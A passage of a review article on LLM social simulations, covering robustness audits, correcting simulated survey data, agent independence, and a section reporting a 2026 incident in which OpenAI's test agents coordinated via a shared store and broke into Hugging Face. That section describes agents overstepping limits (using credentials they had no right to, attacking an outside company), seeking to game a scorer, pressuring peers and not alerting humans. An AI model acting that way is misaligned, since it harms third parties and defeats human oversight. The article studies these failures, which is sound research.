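This evidence doesn't rebut the criticism of simulated societies, because participants in a survey experiment respond separately, while the agents in all 35 reviewed studies interacted.

Anthis and colleagues list six uses for simulations and consider two reasonable already: pilot studies to find flaws in a planned experiment, and exploratory studies to find ideas. Researchers could also use simulations to repeat an existing human study, or to find out which details of a study's design affect its result. The two most ambitious uses are complete studies without human participants, for cases where recruiting people would cost too much or where the experiment would be impossible, such as a major change in government policy.

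Even in pilot studies, simulation is safer for finding confusing questions than for deciding how many people to recruit. Anthis and colleagues include estimating effect sizes among the purposes of such pilots, but Park and colleagues' agents exaggerated effects several times over.

### When the format of a prompt changes the result

Researchers can test a simulation's stability before collecting human data. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues made small changes to two simulations and ran each version 30 times, mainly with GPT-5.2.

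In the first simulation, two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each round, both agents got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Every agent's instructions described it as strategic and keen to maximise its pay-off, but the researchers varied the format of this description, writing it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Pairs given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the paragraph.

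In another of their tests, the partner always cooperated, so an agent earned 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points a round more than agents with the paragraph, which is the largest difference possible. The agents with the table must have defected in practically every round, and those with the paragraph in practically none.

The size of the effect also depended on the model. The difference between formats in the two-agent game was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have shown almost no effect.

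Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative. This effect is harder to interpret than one caused by writing a personality as a bulleted list, which has no human equivalent, because moral language may affect people too. Changing how the prompts presented earlier rounds made little difference, usually less than 10 percentage points.

The second simulation had 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, who posted and replied to one another for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues tested three starting networks, which differed in how strongly agents tended to be linked to others who agreed with them. In the network where this tendency was weakest, 46 per cent of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 54 per cent in the other two. A modest change in the starting links was therefore enough to determine whether most interactions were between agents who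 agreed. Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share from 54 to 57 per cent. Memory length and how often agents were active had no significant effect.

Half is a rough threshold for an echo chamber, because the amount of same-side contact expected by chance depends on the size of each camp and on who has the most connections. Ye and colleagues also point out that sensitivity to the network is not a fault in itself. Real societies differ in who knows whom, so a researcher can keep a finding that depends on the network and state which networks it applies to, but this reasoning does not justify keeping a finding that depends on bullet points.

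The proposed audit has five steps. Researchers first state the claim. They then list the choices that might affect it, including design choices, such as the model, the agents' memory and the population size, and presentation choices, such as the format of a description or the order of instructions. Next, they decide in advance which choices to vary and what result would preserve the claim. After the runs, they report what changed and limit the claim to the conditions under which it held. The verdict can be that the claim is robust, limited in scope, dependent on the implementation, or still uncertain.

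Because researchers can't vary everything, Ye and colleagues advise them to begin with the choices most closely related to the cause they propose, to try several alternatives for each, and to use models from several families before they generalise about "LLM agents". An audit with three formats, four models and 30 repetitions of each combination takes 360 runs, which would cost $1,800 at the lower price in Larooij and Törnberg's example.

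A result that passes an audit is stable but can still be false. DeepSeek's agents hardly reacted to the format, but they may cooperate much more or less often than people do. Only a comparison with people can show whether their cooperation rates are realistic.

### Replacing human answers or correcting simulated ones

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) draws its main distinction between two ways of using human data. Some researchers show that a model matched people in earlier studies, then use it in place of people in a new one. Others collect human answers in the new study and use them to correct the simulated ones.

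Replacing human participants with a model is risky because a model that was accurate on old questions may have a systematic error on the new one. Models have also been unreliable on existing studies. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where human participants had shown none. These maximums may come from different models, but if one model had both rates, a significant simulated effect would provide almost no evidence about whether people show that effect.

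Correction doesn't require an accurate model. Suppose a county has simulated answers for 10,000 residents, 62 per cent of whom support a new bypass. It then asks 400 real residents. The simulation predicts that 60 per cent of these 400 will say yes, but only 52 per cent do. The simulation was 8 points too high for the people the county could check, so the county subtracts 8 points from the overall figure:

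$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_{N} - (\bar{f}_{n} - \bar{y}_{n}) = 0.62 - (0.60 - 0.52) = 0.54$$

Here $\bar{f}_N$ is the simulated average for all 10,000 residents, $\bar{f}_n$ is the simulated average for the 400, and $\bar{y}_n$ is the real average for the 400. The corrected estimate is 54 per cent. This equals the 52 per cent from the real answers plus 2 points, because the simulated average is 2 points higher for all 10,000 residents than for the 400.

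The correction assumes that the 400 are a random sample of the population that the 10,000 profiles represent. If opponents of the bypass were more likely to reply, the corrected estimate would overstate opposition. The county must also use the same model, prompt and kind of personal information for both groups, and it can't have adjusted the prompt to fit the 400, because that would make the error look smaller than it is. The correction treats the real answers as true, so it can't account for people who hide their opinions.

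How much the simulation helps depends on how often it is right about individuals. The variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

The first term is tiny because *N* is 10,000. The second depends on the simulation's errors among the 400. The real answers alone have a margin of error of 4.9 points. If the simulation predicts 80 per cent of the 400 answers correctly, the corrected estimate has a margin of 4.4 points. If it predicts 70 per cent correctly, the margin is 5.4 points, and the county would get a more precise estimate from the real answers alone. The break-even point is about 75 per cent. Park and colleagues' interview-based agents matched 69 per cent of survey answers, although many of those questions had more than two options.

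A better version of the method gives an inaccurate simulation less weight. With 70 per cent accuracy, the best weight is about 0.39, so the county would add 0.8 points to the real figure instead of 2 and report 52.8 per cent. The margin of error would be 4.5 points, about the same as from asking 470 real people. This improvement is worth having if simulated answers are nearly free, but the estimate is still much less precise than a survey of 10,000 real people. Hullman and colleagues likewise warn that the gains may be modest when people's behaviour varies a lot.

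The method requires human answers to the same question, so it can't be used for people in the past or for a policy that nobody has tried. Researchers are most tempted to replace people with a model in these cases.

### Counting agents that have talked to each other

These margins assume that people answer separately, but agents in a simulated society do not. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) examines how conversation affects copies of one model. Each run had eight agents with identical instructions, except that half received one private brief and half received another. The agents divided a $10 million community grant in one scenario and a $5 million budget for retraining workers in the other.

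The agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only with others who had the same brief. They took a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after the conversations. Zheng and colleagues added up how far each agent's scores moved on five traits and averaged the totals over the run. They compared eight such runs with five in which agents had the same briefs but did not talk. In another five, each agent wrote alone, using as many model calls as the talking agents.

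| Comparison | Extra movement, grant | Extra movement, retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation against no activity, same briefs | 0.92 (*p* = 0.0008) | 0.91 (*p* = 0.004) |
| Writing alone against no activity, same briefs | 0.69 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.71 (*p* = 0.008) |
| Conversation against writing alone | 0.23 (*p* = 0.14) | 0.20 (*p* = 0.39) |

The first row is strong evidence that the agents changed. In the grant scenario, agents moved further in every run with conversation than in any run without it. The result held when the researchers repeated the test with random sampling switched off, and five other models moved in the same direction on average. But the change was small, about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

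The other rows make it doubtful that conversation was the main cause. Writing alone produced about three-quarters of the movement, and the remaining difference was not significant in either scenario. A long history of the model's own text in the prompt may be enough to shift its answers.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should count each interacting population as one observation. This is good advice because agents that talk to each other influence each other, as in the towns of Emergence World. Changes in personality test scores support the advice less directly, since agents that wrote alone also changed, even though they could not influence each other and so remained independent. To measure this dependence, researchers would need to test whether agents from the same run resemble each other more than agents from different runs.

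The choice of unit of analysis can change a study's conclusion. Suppose a researcher tests two moderation rules, each in one simulated network of 1,000 agents, and finds less abuse under one of them. The difference would probably be significant in a standard test on the 2,000 agents, but the researcher has only one network for each rule, and two networks with the same rule might have differed as much. Ten networks of 100 agents for each rule would use the same number of agents and show how much networks vary by chance, provided that small networks suit the question.

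### What each purpose requires

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) suggests that what researchers want to claim from a simulation may matter more than whether they should use language models for it. Suppose a social media company is considering limiting how often users can reshare a post, to slow rumours. It could use the same simulation for four purposes, each needing different evidence.

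| Purpose | Example of a claim | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration | The limit might also slow appeals for missing pets | Several runs, prompts and models, then a study with real users |
| Theory building | Rumours spread mainly through a few users with many followers | Many runs with and without such users, and an audit of the choices that could produce the same result |
| Prediction | Rumours will reach 20 per cent fewer users next month | Forecasts recorded in advance, outcomes the model cannot have seen, and a comparison with simpler forecasts |
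| Policy advice | The company should introduce the limit | Successful predictions of earlier changes, an audit across several models, and a small trial with real users |

A mistake in exploration does little harm, because the company would discover in the follow-up study that appeals for pets spread as before. Ye and colleagues therefore ask for only modest checks at this stage, enough to rule out a result that comes from a single prompt, run or model.

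To build theory from simulations, researchers need to separate the proposed cause from the language model's habits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated market in which AI companies compete on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. Language-model agents play the companies, funders and a regulator, while 51 groups of consumers follow fixed rules. The researchers can also replace the agents' decisions with fixed rules. They use this version for statistics because it takes few resources to run many times. They use the smaller number of runs with language models mainly to check that the results point the same way and to read the agents' stated reasons.

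Their validation protocol first tests whether the simulation is a reasonable setting for experiments, then whether a particular finding holds up. The finding here is that keeping a benchmark's questions and scoring weights secret usually brings its scores closer to users' satisfaction, but moves them further from it for a few benchmarks.

If the two versions agree, a quirk of the language model is less likely to have produced the finding. But both versions use the same market, including consumer needs that the researchers set by hand, and Dave and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between scores and satisfaction partly follows from these settings. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. To advise the designers of real benchmarks, they would need data on users' satisfaction before and after actual benchmarks went from public to secret.

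If the company only needs predictions, it can do without an explanation as long as the forecasts are accurate. It should still compare the forecasts with last month's figures and with its own staff's guesses. Anthis and colleagues recommend publicly registering simulated predictions alongside experts' forecasts before anyone collects the data, which would also make it harder to publish only the successes.

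Policy advice needs the most evidence because a simulation that forecasts ordinary months accurately may fail once the company changes the rules. Users might get round the limit by copying and pasting, for example, and the simulation would miss this if its agents could not do the same. A trial in one region would show whether real users do it and let the company compare the simulated effect with the real one before extending the limit to everybody.

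## Observations of agents interacting on live systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability set up a message board, used it to work together for days and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed the agents to work as a team. Earlier that year, people had started sending their own agents to Moltbook, a social network for agents. In most companies, by contrast, agents work under close human review.

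### How isolated agents found one another

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment, on a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, after six days at OpenAI's offices.

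An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken through the specified weakness, and agents given one of these looked for other ways to pass. They all downloaded software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent found it could leave short texts in the store and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

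These agents may already have been familiar with the idea of a board. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents had been leaving notes for one another in the store since May, when one asked for a missing file during a training run. OpenAI wiped the store in early July, but it had trained the research model behind most of the July agents while the earlier board existed. If the notes helped agents complete tasks, training could have reinforced the habit of looking for them. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases.

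The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents coordinate without any preparation, but much better evidence that running agents in separate environments doesn't keep them independent if they share a service. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, but this investigation did not cover training.

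### Roles and conventions without a designer

About 37,400 messages shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked questions or made requests, and 3,800 dealt with coordination. Most messages were not orders, but some agents still took on distinct roles. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, this successor sent about 10 per cent of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

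Other agents began looking for agents with little budget left and persuading them to run experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the rest useful information.

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could post "HOLD" to stop others from changing something, or "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded a backup. The owner thanked it on returning. The rules worked less well when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead.

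METR traced how personal mailboxes became a convention among the agents. On 9 July an agent created one, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main message list had become too long to read easily. Several hours after that, another agent inspected a personal mailbox and copied the pattern. Mailboxes eventually held more than 19,000 messages.

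The spread of mailboxes supports the laboratory finding that agents can form conventions without a central authority. But mailboxes solved a problem, so their spread shows that agents copy useful ideas. That is less surprising than a whole group settling on an arbitrary name, as happened in the naming game.

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached. Some experiments required an agent to end its own run, so an agent working alone could not have learned the result. However, the group did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and it had no single agent with the same total budget to compare with the group.

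### A false belief that hundreds of agents shared

Within hours of starting the board, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. As METR understands it, they could have submitted this flag and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to make their results look legitimate because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way, a check that OpenAI had not set up.

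The belief was reasonable at first, because the instructions said that other approaches would fail and the agents had drawn the same conclusion from the ExploitGym paper. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were likely to interpret these texts similarly. They also passed the belief on to each other. The founder, for example, told its successor in its notes that the scorer was strict. The case therefore involves both correlated errors and the spread of an error through conversation, and the records don't show how much each contributed.

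Agents did correct other mistakes. Their environments sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that a memory shortage caused this. The theory lost support after agents reported resets that had happened with plenty of memory free. When another agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets, others quickly pointed out that the prediction had been wrong.

The difference probably comes from the evidence the agents had. Every reset tested the theory where the whole group could see the result, but an agent stopped running once it submitted its flag, so it could not report its score. Without scores, hundreds of agents repeating the same reading of the same paper gave the group little more evidence than one agent's reading.

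### Why agents joined the attack, and whether any objected

The attack began after an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and then a way to read files on the company's systems. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. METR had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the agents that joined gave in their reasoning during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

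| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR infers that learning how the scorer worked was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the sample, compared with about 30 per cent for solutions or records. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the search for solutions. The accounts are compatible, since most agents mentioned both motives and METR did not check the labels in detail.

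Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after an agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, which showed the others that the attack could work. The high rate and one agent's justification for continuing, "task impossible, peers doing it", suggest conformity, but these agents had new evidence, unlike those that changed their answers in the conformity experiments. Agents with the same model and goal might also have made the same choice on their own.

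The experiments that put an agent's own task at risk provide better evidence of social pressure. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment and then tried to postpone it. Another urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in. In Rehm's simulated fishery, a sentence about duty to the community had a similar effect on agents voting on their own removal.

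Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided changing or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that vetoed it used the same name as the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

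METR's search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and some told the message board instead. The other agents on the board were therefore a poor substitute for human oversight, even though they could veto particular actions.

### What the records leave out

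OpenAI had signs of the problem before July. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation where agents were using the software store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other missed signs. The public learned about the boards only after agents had broken into another company. If agents had found a board and ignored it, probably no one would have investigated, so the incident can't show how often agents behave this way.

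OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could examine, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised the terms as too restrictive and called for the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have.

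The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR warns that this may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent and their coordination more impressive than they were.

The investigators also had no comparison group. They selected transcripts from agents that had used the board, while tens of thousands of others were running the same test. An experiment could give only some agents access to a board, then compare how many in each group attacked an outside system. METR could not try this with the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models ran with reduced safeguards, so the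 rate of such behaviour in this test would not carry over to publicly released versions.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum similar to Reddit, where only agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity. The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, a framework that prompts an agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post.

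*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of the 1.5 million registered agents had posted or commented. It also cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the registered agents. A security flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at the time between posts:

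$$\text{coefficient of variation} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

An agent that wakes on a fixed schedule should have a low coefficient, while one whose owner prompts it at irregular times should have a high one. Li classified 9,838 agents with at least five posts, about 18 per cent of the agents in the data. Li treats the 15.3 per cent of these that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

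Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits the theory, because closely involved owners would probably reconnect their agents sooner.

However, the shutdown could distort the measure. Suppose an agent posted every four hours for a fortnight, except during the shutdown. It would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, giving a coefficient of about 1.02. The method would classify this regular agent as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded the shutdown.

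Irregular timing can also occur without a person's involvement. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes. That rate suggests a program was posting, but not on a four-hour schedule.

Regular timing doesn't show that an agent chose its own words either, because owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). One set of instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tells an agent to avoid strong opinions and to stay out of a discussion when in doubt. An agent with these instructions might look shy even if nobody prompted it again.

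*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of human involvement. Posting patterns and profile disclosures suggest that people steered 15 to 20 per cent of active posters to some degree. The true figure depends partly on whether writing an agent's personality counts as steering. If it does, the share is probably close to 100 per cent.

Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's own design, and one was mixed. Li concludes that people were behind the great majority of the viral stories. Given the doubts about timing, it is safer to say that nobody has shown agents started any of them on their own.

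### How Moltbook compares with human networks

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites two studies in which a small share of Moltbook's agents and posts accounted for most of the activity and popularity, as in human communities. However, upvotes were more concentrated than in human social and economic systems, with the top 10 per cent of posts receiving 96.64 per cent of them. Spam may explain part of this, because automated posts for creating digital tokens made up 58 per cent of the raw posts in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*.

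The conversations were also shallow. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment. Autonomous agents returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do in human social networks. The schedule may be partly responsible, because an agent that runs every few hours and reads the newest posts may never see a reply to something it wrote earlier. Four accounts also produced 32 per cent of all comments until the platform intervened, so statistics for the whole forum can reflect the behaviour of a few programs more than that of the wider group.

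*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. It found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, and that they adopted and enforced each community's norms. This agrees with the experiments on conventions, but the cause is harder to identify here. Moltbook gives agents a file of suggestions about what to post, and Li found that posts following it received 4.9 times as much engagement as others. Agents could therefore become more alike by imitating each other, by pursuing rewards or by following the same file. Changing the file for only some communities would help separate these explanations.

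Moltbook provides little evidence on shared errors, because most discussions of consciousness or religion have no agreed answer to check them against. It also lacks a matched human comparison, which *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* treats as its most important gap. The paper suggests applying the same analysis to a similar Reddit forum.

### Agents in ordinary use

Most deployed agents have far less freedom than those on Moltbook. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in use or in pilot trials.

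The survey found that 59 per cent of systems used several models, but only 22 respondents answered that question. It doesn't give the share with several agents, and a single agent can use several models. A telephone assistant, for example, may use one model to write a reply and another to speak it. Only about 8 per cent of the systems mainly served other software, so agents that dealt mostly with other companies' agents were probably rare.

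In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers set the order of the work in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and it did so in a closed test environment.

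Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own software instead of using an outside framework, although 61 per cent of survey respondents used one. Teams said they wrote their own for flexibility, simplicity and security. Laboratory results for AutoGen may therefore not apply directly to the systems that many companies run.

People still review much of what agents do. In the survey, 68 per cent of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. About three-quarters of respondents relied on people to check results, though only 31 answered that question. By contrast, many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran for days without a person intervening.

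Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks and at events about agents, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all deployed systems. The survey also ended almost a year ago, and developers may have given stronger models more freedom since then.

The study did not measure conventions, conformity or shared errors. Agents that follow a fixed sequence have little opportunity to invent conventions, but they can still share errors. Half of the interviewed teams combined models, for reasons that included lower cost, handling speech and the difficulty of moving to a new version. Pan and colleagues don't mention independent checking as a reason.

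Some teams have a language model judge each answer, and they send the answers it judges with low confidence to an expert. They also have people check a random sample of those judged with high confidence. This sample is especially useful for finding errors that the judge shares with the agent, because the judge may approve them with high confidence.
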